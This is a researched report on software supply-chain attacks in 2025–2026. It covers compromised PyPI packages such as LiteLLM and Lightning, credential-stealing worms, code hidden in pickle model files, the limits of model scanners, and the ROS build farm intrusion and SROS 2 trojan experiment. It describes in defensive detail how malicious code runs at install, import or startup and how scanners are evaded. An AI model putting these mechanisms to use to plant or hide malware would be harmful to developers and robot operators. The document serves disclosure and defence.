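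The malicious releases did not affect people who ran LiteLLM from its official Docker image, because the image pinned the versions of its dependencies. Many others received LiteLLM as a dependency of an AI agent framework or similar tool, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns them too. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing, but a signed malicious release, version 1.107.0, appeared in October 2026.

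### How long the LiteLLM versions were available

LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, the point at which PyPI blocks installation. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI imposed the quarantine. Its timeline also puts the first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than LiteLLM's time for the quarantine. Counting from 10:39 UTC, the exposure ended at about 13:11.

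The download estimates differ for the same reason. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who used PyPI's public download data and found 46,996 downloads in only 46 minutes. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 over PyPI's longer period, so the two counts are broadly compatible.

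As with torchtriton, neither is a count of victims, not least because one automated pipeline can download the same package many times a day.

PyPI also compared its count with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, and estimated that 40 to 50% of installs were fetching the latest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions.

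LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check which version they received. That window ends well after the quarantine, but the caution is reasonable because a company's private copy of PyPI may keep supplying a file after PyPI has blocked it.

### How one theft leads to the next

Three days after the LiteLLM compromise, attackers used another stolen token to publish malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services. These versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces this token theft to Trivy as well.

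A stolen credential is especially useful to attackers if it can publish software. A malicious package runs on developers' machines and collects publishing tokens from those who maintain packages of their own. The attackers use these tokens to release malicious versions of those packages, which then run on more developers' machines. Build pipelines speed up the spread because they install packages often.

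The attackers can wait before using a stolen token. LiteLLM's malicious releases came five days after Trivy's, and Boost Security suspected that the group had stolen more credentials than it had time to exploit. A project may therefore remain at risk long after it has removed the malicious package, unless it also replaces every credential the package could have read. This is difficult to do, and Trivy's maintainers still left the attackers a way back in even though they knew of the first theft.

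A chain of compromises in April needed very little human action. On 22 April attackers replaced a Docker image of KICS, Checkmarx's security scanner. The image was tagged "latest", a tag designed to move to each new version. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, an automatic update tool pulled the image into the pipeline of Bitwarden, a password manager, the same evening. This led to a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line program.

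Some malware, such as the Shai-Hulud worm, automates the whole cycle. Shai-Hulud, which its users have revised several times, steals developers' credentials and uses them to add malicious code to the packages those developers maintain. This lets it spread without an operator choosing each victim. Worms can also cross between programming languages. The malicious Lightning release of April 2026 was a Python package, but it contained code for handling publishing tokens for npm, the JavaScript registry.

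Revoking stolen publishing tokens quickly can prevent attackers from using them. In September 2025, attackers altered the pipelines of many GitHub projects to send out stored secrets, including PyPI tokens. PyPI invalidated the affected tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used any of them on PyPI (PyPI, 2025).

### Later cases in April and May 2026

Attackers compromised other genuine packages by similar methods that spring. OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026) describes the entry route for xinference, Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (2026) covers Lightning, and Nesbitt covers the remaining cases.

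| Package | Date (2026) | Entry route | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| xinference 2.6.0, 2.6.1 and 2.6.2 | 22 April | A malicious pull request took secrets from the pipeline | Credential stealer |
| elementary-data 0.23.3 | April | A comment on GitHub ran as a command in the pipeline | Stealer of login keys and cloud credentials |
| lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 30 April | Direct upload with a valid credential of unknown origin | Credential stealer that also handled npm and GitHub tokens |
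| mistralai and guardrails-ai | May | Poisoned cache, then theft of a publishing credential | Malicious wheels, associated with the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign |

xinference runs AI models on a user's own servers, which tend to hold cloud credentials. Unlike LiteLLM's, its malicious code was visible on GitHub. OX Security's *Xinference allegedly hacked by TeamPCP, Malicious Package In PyPi* (2026) found it in a commit that the project's bot account made on 22 April. Comparing the package with its public source might therefore have shown no difference, whereas a review of the new commit could have caught it. OX Security's headline puts more than 600,000 "at risk", but this is the package's total number of downloads, and the company did not know how many users the attack affected.

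The pipeline for elementary-data, a data-monitoring tool, inserted the text of comments into a shell command, much as Ultralytics had done with branch names, so an attacker could run commands without opening a pull request. A two-day-old account posted a comment containing a command, and the malicious release was on PyPI ten minutes later. The injected command had enough permission to start the project's real publishing job, so the attacker did not need to steal a stored token.

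Lightning is a popular toolkit for training PyTorch models, with more than 11 million downloads a month. Costa found several signs that the malicious versions had not come from Lightning's usual pipeline. GitHub had no release for either version, and the uploads came from a machine with a newer version of Python. The pipeline also normally publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but only one received new versions. Snyk notes that 2.6.2 had been missing from PyPI for six weeks. This may have helped the attacker, because a developer waiting for it had little reason to be suspicious when it arrived.

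How the attacker obtained Lightning's credential is still unclear. Nesbitt treats the case as a leaked token and argues that Trusted Publishing alone would have prevented it. Costa is more careful because the evidence also fits the takeover of a maintainer's account or computer. In that case Trusted Publishing would be a weaker defence, since someone who controls a maintainer's PyPI account could probably change the publishing settings or create a new token. Lightning AI, the company behind the toolkit, was still investigating when it last updated its advisory on 12 May.

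That advisory, which appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), names the package as pytorch-lightning, but Costa found malicious versions only of the lightning package. The names are easy to confuse, so users should check for both.

The attacks on mistralai, a library for using Mistral's AI models, and guardrails-ai, which checks the output of models, used the same method as the attack on Ultralytics. A pull request ran a stranger's code, which poisoned the cache, and the publishing job then restored that cache. Nesbitt is inconsistent about which credential the attacker stole next. One passage describes a short-lived Trusted Publishing permission taken from the memory of the running job, and another refers to a stored token at mistralai.

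If the first version is right, Trusted Publishing gave no protection, because the malicious code was already inside the job that had permission to publish. A project can prevent this by never restoring a shared cache in a job that builds or publishes releases. Nesbitt found the same combination of a risky trigger and a shared cache in 1,348 repositories linked to PyPI packages. That number is an upper limit, because the scan covered only the pipeline files, and other settings might block an attack.

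### Attribution and arrests

Researchers attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals data and extorts its victims. The malware in Trivy contained the group's name. Aqua Security acknowledged that someone else could have put it there, but found the attribution plausible because the malware resembled TeamPCP's earlier tools. The evidence connecting the two attacks to each other is better. After each one, many GitHub accounts filled the public discussion with meaningless comments, and Boost Security found that at least 72% of the accounts used against LiteLLM had also appeared in the Trivy discussion.

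The attribution of the xinference attack is disputed. Its malware also contained TeamPCP's name, but the group publicly denied involvement and blamed a copycat. Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, found that the malware had the same overall structure and list of targets as the LiteLLM malware. Unlike the LiteLLM malware, it did not encrypt the stolen data or try to stay on the machine. These differences fit either a copycat or a simplified version by the same people. Neither the name, which anyone can copy, nor a criminal group's denial is strong evidence.

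Someone claimed responsibility for the Lightning attack in TeamPCP's name, but nobody has verified the claim. Costa prefers to group the attack with others that used similar techniques, under the label Mini Shai-Hulud, without naming a culprit. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the source code of the third version of Shai-Hulud appeared online in May. Other attackers could then use the worm too, which made attribution even harder.

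Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the men face 14 charges in total and that police allege both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* (Otto, 2026) reports that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations.

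## Where the malicious code sits and when it runs

Malicious code can run when pip installs a package, when a program imports it, when Python starts, or when a program loads a model file. This timing determines which files a defender has to inspect and whether a test installation would reveal the code.

### Installation scripts and imports

The package 10Cent10 ran its malicious code during installation. According to Ryan and colleagues, version 999.0.4 replaced the normal install command in `setup.py` with one that gave an outside machine a command line on the victim's computer. The very high version number suggests an attempt at dependency confusion.

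A defender should check `setup.py` and the build settings in `pyproject.toml` for custom install commands and any code that uses the network or starts another program. It is safer to download the archive from PyPI's website and unpack it by hand than to fetch it with pip, because pip may run a source distribution's build code to work out its dependencies, even for a download or a dry run. The check has to be thorough, because only 7% of the lines in Ryan and colleagues' sample of malicious packages were malicious.

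The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only on import, so a test that installed the package without importing it would have found nothing. To find this kind of attack, a defender should first read `__init__.py`, which Python runs when a program imports any part of the package. In the other modules, the defender should start with code outside functions, which also runs on import.

Ryan and colleagues counted 266 instances of malicious code set to run at installation and 25 set to run at import. A check at installation would therefore catch much of the ordinary malware on PyPI, but it would have missed torchtriton and LiteLLM.

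### Python startup files

When Python starts, it normally reads every file ending in `.pth` in the folder of installed packages. These files mainly add folders to the list that Python searches for modules. However, Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, and one line can hold several commands. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) explains this behaviour and proposes changing it.

LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a startup file of this kind, which HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies as `litellm_init.pth`. Because pip is a Python program, a victim who checked their LiteLLM version with pip would usually have run the malware again.

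Python also imports modules named `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize` at startup if it finds them. *Event Triggered Execution*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists both alongside `.pth` files as ways to keep malicious code running on a machine.

A defender should look for all three in the package's file listing before installing it. According to *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, wheels can contain `.pth` files, so they need this check too. A test has to restart Python after installation to trigger them.

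`.pth` files have legitimate uses, so finding one does not prove an attack. The opening post of *Idea*, a Python forum thread about asking users to approve startup files, gives the example of editable installs, which let developers run a package from its source folder. It also warns that these files can turn a brief compromise of one dependency into a compromise of everything that runs in the same Python installation.

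Python's developers accepted Warsaw's proposal in April 2026. Python 3.15 introduces separate `.start` files, which name a function to run at startup. `import` lines in `.pth` files will keep working for three more years, after which Python will ignore them. A malicious package can still use a `.start` file, and in the forum thread *PEP 829* one participant objected to any mention of security in the proposal. Another argued that the file listing alone will show whether a package runs code at startup. That will help defenders only after the old lines stop working, and until then they have to check both kinds of file.

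### Compiled code

Many machine-learning packages contain compiled extensions, which are modules written in a language such as C++ and translated into machine code. Python runs this code at import, so a check at installation misses it too, and a reviewer can't read it as text.

The torchtriton package posed a similar problem. Its malicious program was a separate compiled file, not an extension, and the package's Python code started it at import. Someone reading that code could have seen that it started a program, but not what the program did. Ryan and colleagues counted 35 instances of packages running a compiled program and 22 of packages downloading one.

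A defender can list a release's compiled files, which usually end in `.so` on Linux and `.pyd` on Windows, and compare them with those in the previous release. A new file deserves an explanation, but an altered one is harder to judge because compiled files often change between releases for ordinary reasons.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To share it, a developer saves the weights and information about how they fit together. Python's pickle format is convenient for this because it can save almost any Python object. PyTorch's usual model files are pickles inside a zip archive.

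A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object. Some instructions import a function or class by name, and others call it with values from the file. Ordinary models need both kinds. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format sets almost no limit on which function a file can name. An attacker can name one that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file, before the program has used the model.

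Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, released a safer format called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and has no instructions for calling functions, so loading one can't run code the way loading a pickle can. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who use safetensors must distribute the model's architecture, custom layers and data preparation separately, and users have to trust that code instead.

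PyTorch's own protection, weights-only loading, has been the default since version 2.6. It still reads pickles but blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list. Many legitimate models need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles, and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that weights-only loading would reject. It also rejected all 51 YOLOv11 models they tested, which are made for the Ultralytics toolkit.

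Users can add functions to the approved list, but they have to judge whether each one is safe. Some libraries switch the protection off, including flair, a text-processing library whose users may not realise they are loading models without it.

Weights-only loading has also had flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes one, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, that let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports attacks that got past both weights-only loading and ten scanners. Weights-only loading is still much safer than unrestricted loading, but loading a file from an unknown source remains risky.

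Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues last measured its use. Of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% contained a pickle. Repositories that offered only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month. Many others offered both pickle and safetensors files, so users should check which file their program actually loads. Even developers who publish a language model's weights as safetensors sometimes include a pickle that records the training settings.

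### The fake Alibaba AI Labs packages

In May 2025 an attacker used misleading names to pass off three PyPI packages as a toolkit for Alibaba's AI Labs services. The security company ReversingLabs found that the packages had no connection with Alibaba and none of the advertised functions. Two of them contained a PyTorch model with malicious code in it.

The code collected the username, the machine's network address and the user's Git settings. It also looked up the victim's employer in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China, so the attacker was probably targeting Chinese developers. The packages appeared on 19 May and stayed on PyPI for less than a day. ReversingLabs estimates that they were downloaded about 1,600 times.

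ReversingLabs writes that the model loaded as soon as the packages were installed, but the code that loaded it was in `__init__.py`, which runs at import. OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025) also reports that the code ran at import. A check that only installed the packages would therefore have missed the theft.

The attacker probably hid the code in a model because few security tools looked inside model files. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) adds that an extra layer of encoding further disguised the code. But a reviewer could still have read the Python code that loaded the model and asked why a toolkit for an online service loads a model on import.

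Weights-only loading protects people who use trustworthy code to open an untrusted model. It would have been little help here because the attacker had also written the loading code and could have turned the protection off.

### What scanners of model files catch

Hugging Face scans uploaded models. Some common scanners read a file without loading it and look for functions on a blocklist. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compared four scanners against their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and records how it uses the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three sites in spring 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face.

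The table also gives results for Kellas and colleagues' test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. The tools listed include weights-only loading and PickleBall, a loader from the same team that uses the source code of the library that made a model to determine which functions the model may call. For these two, "caught" means that the tool refused to load the model.

| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) | Malicious Hugging Face models caught (of 41) |
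|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |
| Weights-only loading | 84 | 95 | Not tested |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not tested |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because Ali and Case used ModelShield to find those 41 models. In a fairer test, they ran the other four scanners on 10,000 models and checked every model the scanners flagged. Only 8 of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had detected 5 of the 8. The four scanners raised about 70 false alarms for every malicious model they found.

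ModelShield missed 37 models in the test set, but 23 of them did nothing harmful when they ran, and most of those 23 only printed a message. Digregorio and colleagues tested a similar tool on 334 models from the same set and reported no misses and no false alarms. The results probably differ because they counted as malicious only behaviour that aims to compromise the user's machine.

Fickling's results varied most. It can't read some of the archive formats that PyTorch uses, which probably affected its results more on the test set than on the 41 models. A scanner's detection rate on one collection of models therefore doesn't reliably predict its rate on another.

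Some scanners rely on a list of forbidden functions, which can never be complete because many other functions can have the same effect. Harmless models also use some of the listed functions. Other failures occur when scanners can't unpack a compressed format or crash on damaged files that PyTorch can still load. Ali and Case tried 29 published evasion methods on four scanners, and no scanner caught them all.

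Running a model avoids many of these problems but misses code that activates only on a particular input or date, or that needs software the test machine lacks. The tool also has to use the model after loading it, because 19 of the 41 malicious models did nothing suspicious until they were used.

Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its model file was only 10 kilobytes. When a program loaded the file, code in the file tried to give an outside machine control of the computer. It had 108 downloads over three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, although anyone who compared the file's size with the model's description could have spotted the problem.

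### Unsafe use of pickle in LeRobot

Pickle can also be dangerous in a program that never loads a stranger's model. The robot-learning toolkit LeRobot can split a robot's work between two machines. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes them as a policy server, which runs the model that chooses the robot's movements, and a robot client, which carries them out.

The two programs exchanged messages as unencrypted pickles and did not check who had sent them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker who could reach either program over the network could run code on the machine running it. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.1, and VulnCheck rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 in *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*. An attacker who took over the policy server could presumably also choose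 the robot's movements.

The LeRobot flaw is an ordinary vulnerability, not a backdoor, because there is no sign that anyone put it there to cause harm. Scanning model files would not have found it, since the dangerous pickles arrive as network messages. Valentin Lobstein, the researcher credited with finding the flaw, noticed that LeRobot's code contained comments to silence a security checker's warnings about pickle (The Hacker News, 2026).

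Another researcher had reported the same problem in December 2025. LeRobot's developers acknowledged it in January and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, explained that the security of deployed robots had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had mainly been a research tool. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency knew of a working demonstration in April but recorded no real attacks.

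The developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which they released on 7 July. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw. GCVE's record, updated a week later, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which is consistent with a fix but doesn't confirm one.

The announcement also advises anyone who needs an older NVIDIA robot model, GR00T N1.5, to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, which still has the flaw. Those users should allow only trusted machines to reach the policy server and the robot client, or avoid splitting the work between two machines.

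### What the payloads have done

Most payloads in the known cases steal credentials, including those in torchtriton, LiteLLM, xinference and elementary-data. Cryptocurrency mining is rarer. The Ultralytics payload was a miner, but none of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found mined cryptocurrency.

Some payloads give an attacker remote access. 10Cent10 and anthropy did this by opening a command line, which may last only as long as the connection. The LiteLLM malware also installed a background service that kept checking an outside server for another program to run. On Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, it tried to install that service on every machine. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed the service, so HiddenLayer advises victims to look for the service's files and rebuild affected systems.

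Other payloads, such as the Shai-Hulud worm, spread to more packages. A maintainer who has installed an infected package therefore has to check their own recent releases as well as their computer.

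## The ROS build farm compromise and a trojaned ROS 2 package

At the end of May 2019, Open Robotics disclosed that someone had broken into build.ros.org, the machine that ran the build farm for ROS 1, the first generation of ROS. It is the best-documented intrusion into ROS's own servers. The intruder was probably after computing power, which payloads on PyPI rarely steal. An intruder on that machine could have altered any official ROS 1 package without stealing a maintainer's credentials.

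### The intrusion into build.ros.org

In *Security issue on ROS build farm*, Open Robotics staff member gerkey wrote that the intruders had gained enough control of the machine to use the private key that signed ROS packages and to push packages into the public repository. Open Robotics had no reason to believe that they had done so, but could not rule it out. Open Robotics took the machine offline and began to set up a new farm.

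The intruders probably got in through Jenkins, the program that schedules and runs the farm's build jobs. Open Robotics suspected a vulnerability in Jenkins's Groovy plugin, which lets jobs run Groovy scripts. The intruders then raised their access rights on the machine so that they could access the signing key. Some organisations ran private copies of the build farm and may have had the same flaw, so Open Robotics advised everyone who used Jenkins to update the plugin.

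Independent security experts joined the investigation. In its first days, Open Robotics saw no sign of anything more than a "commodity attack" by a group that wanted to use the farm's processors. Such an attack uses ready-made tools against any server with the right flaw. A build farm suits such a group because it has powerful machines that are normally busy.

Open Robotics nevertheless warned that it would probably never be able to completely rule out interference with its packages. It gave no reasons, but intruders with that much control of a machine can edit or delete its logs. If they had altered a package, the farm's real key could have signed it, so a valid signature would not rule out tampering. Rebuilding every package and comparing the results might not have been conclusive either, because builds of the same source often differ even without tampering, unless the project has made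 its builds reproducible.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for cloud software, lists the case in a catalogue of supply-chain compromises. CNCF TAG Security's *Security issue on ROS build farm* classifies it as a chain of attacks through development tools, publishing infrastructure and signing. This classification describes the access the intruders gained, and there is still no evidence that any user received an altered package.

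### What apt's signature proves, and what a stolen key allows

apt checks one signature, on the repository's index, and hashes link that index to every package. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the index, but not who was using the key. A thief who has the key can change a package, recalculate the hashes and sign a new index, and apt will install the result without a warning.

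In 2019 the intruders could have done this by pushing an altered package into the official repository, which would have delivered it to every robot that installed or upgraded that package. They could also have copied the key and used it elsewhere. The installation instructions used unencrypted addresses for packages.ros.org, so an attacker on a robot's network could have answered in place of the real server with a forged repository. Cleaning the build farm would not have prevented this, because the copied key would still have worked against every robot that trusted it.

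The instructions at the time also gave the key more power than it needed, because they used `apt-key`, which makes apt accept a key for any repository on the machine. An attacker who stole the ROS key could therefore have signed a fake copy of Ubuntu's own repository. Newer set-ups avoid this with the `Signed-By` setting, which ties a key to one repository.

The same key signed ROS 2 packages, although a separate server, build.ros2.org, built them. Open Robotics said in its notice *Key rotation for ROS 2 apt repositories* that it believed those repositories were intact. It replaced the key but left the packages unchanged. This was reasonable, since the key alone did not let anyone put files on the ROS 2 server.

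One user tried to rebuild a container with the new key while the old one still signed the ROS 1 packages. apt could not authenticate ten packages and stopped the installation, although Open Robotics had produced all of them. apt's check depends entirely on which key signed the index, so it would have let altered packages through if the old key had signed them and the container had still trusted that key.

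### The rebuild and the replacement key

Open Robotics generated a new key pair and rebuilt every Ubuntu package for four ROS 1 releases (Indigo, Kinetic, Lunar and Melodic). It started with the core of Kinetic to check that the new farm worked. It built the packages in dependency order, so that each one depended on other newly built packages rather than files from the old farm. On 7 June 2019, about a week and a half after the response began, tfoote (2019) announced that packages.ros.org was using the new key.

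The rebuild removed anything the intruders might have inserted during a build or added to the repository. It would not have cleaned a robot that had already installed an altered package, because the package could have left behind a program that would survive an upgrade. The public instructions covered keys and repository addresses but not how to examine a robot. No malicious package was known, so users had nothing specific to look for.

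Open Robotics moved the packages for older releases to another server, snapshots.ros.org, without rebuilding them. It signed the index there with that server's own key and told users to make their own risk assessments. The new signature protects the packages from later changes but is no evidence that they were clean when they were moved. If the intruders altered a package before the move, it now has a valid signature, even though they never had the new key.

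The snapshots server was meant to give people about six months to move to a newer release. It has lasted much longer because researchers use it to repeat old work and older Docker images depend on it. Anyone who uses it to install a release from before the 2019 rebuild takes a small risk that no longer exists in the rest of ROS.

Users of packages.ros.org had to add the new public key and remove the old one by hand. Leaving the old key in place broke nothing, so users who skipped that step had little reason to notice. A reply to tfoote's announcement gave a different removal command for Ubuntu 14.04 and earlier, which suggests that the official one did not work there. Some users may have followed the instructions and still trusted the old key.

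Many other files contained the key's identifier, including the recipes for Docker images and the settings of automated build jobs. Snapcraft, a tool that packages software for Ubuntu, also trusted the retired key, and its developers began to remove the key. There is no count of the machines that still trust it, and unmaintained robots could easily be among them.

### Key management since 2019

The replacement key caused its own disruption two years later. According to Katherine_Scott and nuclearsandwich (2021), in *Post-mortem*, the team had created it in a hurry and left the default expiry date of two years. Somebody noticed the date, and the team agreed to review how it handled keys, but never did. (The post-mortem dates the rebuilt farm to 2018, but the key's own record gives 30 May 2019 as its creation date.)

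The key expired on 29 May 2021, and apt stopped accepting updates from the ROS repositories. *ROS GPG Key Expiration Incident* includes a user's copy of the error message, which says that updating from such a repository "can't be done securely". Nobody had attacked ROS this time, but robots could not receive security fixes until their owners fetched a new copy of the public key.

The team fixed the problem by publishing the same key with a later expiry date, 1 June 2025, which covered the support period of Ubuntu 20.04. It considered replacing the private key but decided to change no more than necessary. Extending the key was the quickest way to restore updates. However, an expiry date limits how long an undetected thief can use a key against machines that never receive an extended copy, and the new date made that period four years longer.

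Katherine_Scott and nuclearsandwich also proposed a more durable arrangement, in which the team would create a root key, keep it somewhere physically secure, and use it to approve a separate subkey for each repository. A robot that trusts the root key could accept a new subkey without its owner doing anything. If someone stole one subkey from a server, the team could replace it, and the other repositories would be unaffected. The proposal also included packages that would deliver new keys through apt and a schedule for changing the subkeys.

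Progress was slow. In 2023 the snapshots server's key expired too, because the team had overlooked that server when it chose the 2025 date. In the forum thread *Again... Snapshot repo GPG key expired*, a maintainer explained that almost any change to a key would require manual work on every machine that used the repositories, so the team had tried to design a single perfect migration, which led to "a bit of paralysis". It also found that it didn't understand hardware-backed keys and subkeys well enough to carry out the plan. The transfer of Open Robotics staff to the company Intrinsic took up more of its time.

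The same thread shows how users can weaken their own protection when they try to fix a key problem. A user installing ROS on a small NVIDIA computer got an error that a public key was missing. They copied the key's identifier from the error message, downloaded that key from a public key server, and told apt to trust it. This worked, and they recommended the method to others. But the identifier in the message belongs to whichever key signed the repository, and anyone can upload a key to a public server. If an attacker had forged the repository, the method would have made the robot trust the attacker's key. A user should instead compare the identifier with the one in ROS's official instructions.

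The packages proposed in 2021 came out in May 2025, days before the main key was due to expire again. `ros-apt-source` (for ROS 1) and `ros2-apt-source` (for ROS 2) supply the public key and its later replacements. The ROS Infrastructure PMC, the committee that looks after ROS's servers, called them a first step towards changing keys without breaking users' machines.

Delivering keys through updates works well for planned changes but less well after a theft, because the new key reaches the robot through the repository that the old key signs. Someone who had stolen the old key and could intercept the robot's traffic could deliver a key of their own the same way. The root key in the 2021 plan was meant to deal with this, but there is no sign that ROS has introduced it.

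Companies that download ROS packages from a mirror, a copy of the repository on another server, can end up with an outdated key. On Ubuntu 22.04 and later, the new package writes the key into the file that contains the repository's address. If someone copies that file and changes the address, the key in the copy will not change when the package is updated. A maintainer recommended pointing the mirror's settings to the separate key file, which the package keeps current.

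The expiry on 1 June 2025 still caused problems. Official Docker images contained the expired key until the maintainers rebuilt them. The snapshots server's separate key expired at the same time, and the new packages do not cover it. In the discussion under the ROS Infrastructure PMC's guide, two users reported that this had disrupted their work, and one had seen many automated jobs fail for nearly a week. The maintainers eventually extended the snapshots key, which had the same identifier in 2025 as in 2023. It is less clear whether they replaced the private half of the main key or only extended the key again.

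The signing key does not appear to have changed again in 2026. ROS's managers are now reviewing who can alter its source code. According to July minutes from the project's management committee (ROS PMC, 2026), about 60 people are expected to lose access to two of the main GitHub organisations for ROS 2. They can change code or run automated jobs although they are not approved committers, and some of the accounts come from companies that no longer work on ROS. An attacker who stole the password to any of these accounts might gain the same access. The committee planned to warn people first and had not yet removed anyone.

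The committee's leader, who currently also handles security, considers a security officer one of three essential roles for the project. The job is becoming more important, partly because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), the non-profit that runs ROS's servers, to publish known vulnerabilities to downstream users. The build farm for ROS 2 still runs on Jenkins, and OSRF (2026) scheduled an upgrade for 3 August. Regular upgrades of this kind are the most direct defence against the method the 2019 intruders probably used to get in.

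### A trojaned security tool for ROS 2

Nobody knows whether the 2019 intruders altered a package, but a later experiment tested what an altered package could do to a robot. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) put malicious code into the tool that protects a ROS 2 robot's internal messages, then used the credentials the code stole to take control of a small vehicle.

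ROS programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels called topics. One topic may carry camera images and another the commands for the motors. In a default set-up, any program on the robot's network can publish on any topic. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of walking robots, points out that ROS 1 had no authentication and relied on keeping outsiders off the network. ROS 2 has optional authentication and encryption, and a set of tools called SROS 2 (Secure ROS 2) configures them.

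With SROS 2 enabled, each node needs a private key, a certificate that identifies it, and a permission file that lists the topics it may use. SROS 2 stores these files in a folder called a keystore, and the part that belongs to one node or group of nodes is called an enclave. Other nodes accept anyone who presents valid credentials, so anyone with a copy of the keystore can join the robot's network as a legitimate member.

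Sakib and colleagues took the role of a third-party distributor of SROS 2. They altered its command-line tool and built an ordinary Ubuntu package from it. The tool's commands still worked, but when a user created a keystore or an enclave, the tool also sent a copy of the new files over the network to the researchers. It needed no special rights, because the user who creates a keystore can already read it.

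A test that only installed this package would have missed the malicious code, which ran only when one of those two commands was used. A reviewer would also have had trouble detecting it because part of the code was compiled.

The vehicle was a QCar2, a research platform from Quanser, running ROS 2 Humble on a private network. It drove a route with four stop signs. A camera node published images, and a detection node used Ultralytics' YOLOv8 model to detect stop signs in them. A control node chose the speed and steering, and an interface node passed the control node's commands to the motors. Each node had its own enclave.

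The researchers first confirmed that SROS 2 was working. A second vehicle on the same network, without the stolen files, could not see any of the protected topics. With the files, it could list and publish on all of them. ROS 2 allows several nodes to publish on the same topic, so the attacker did not have to disconnect the real node. The attacker's computer sent forged messages 60 times a second, often enough to override the genuine ones.

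| Forged message | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|
| Throttle fixed at 0.0 | Braked and stopped although its path was clear |
| Throttle fixed at 1.0 | Accelerated suddenly and crashed at high speed |
| Steering fixed at 0.6 in either direction | Turned abruptly and left its route |
| Stop sign 0.6 metres away | Stopped before it reached the sign |
| Stop sign 5.0 metres away | Failed to stop at a sign that was much closer |

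The throttle and steering trials replaced the vehicle's commands. In the two stop-sign trials, the attacker instead falsified information about the road, and the control node, still working correctly, acted on it. Sakib and colleagues list the steering trial under the stop-sign topic, which is probably a mistake because the trial's values are driving commands. They also name the vehicle's laser scanner as a target but give no result for it.

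### Limits of the experiment

The victim had to install the security tool from a third-party distributor. The researchers did not try to get their package into the official ROS repository, where a reviewer would have had to approve the release request. The experiment therefore tested what a malicious package can do once installed, but not how easily one could reach robots through the official repository.

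apt's signature check would not necessarily protect a user who does turn to a third party. apt verifies the index of a repository, so it does not check a signature on a single package file that someone downloads and installs directly. If the distributor runs its own repository, the user has to tell apt to trust the distributor's key, and a malicious package from there will pass.

The attacker also needed a machine on the vehicle's private network. That network had no general internet access, so the computer that received the stolen files and the one that sent the forged messages were both on it. If the robot had been online, the files could have reached a remote attacker, but the attacker would still have needed a way to send messages back to the robot.

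Sakib and colleagues ran each trial once, on one small vehicle, so their results don't show how often the attack succeeds. They expect it to work on any robot that relies on SROS 2 keystores. This is plausible for the credential theft, because SROS 2 creates the same kinds of files for every robot. The physical effects would depend on the robot, and one with a separate emergency brake or a hardware speed limit might not have crashed.

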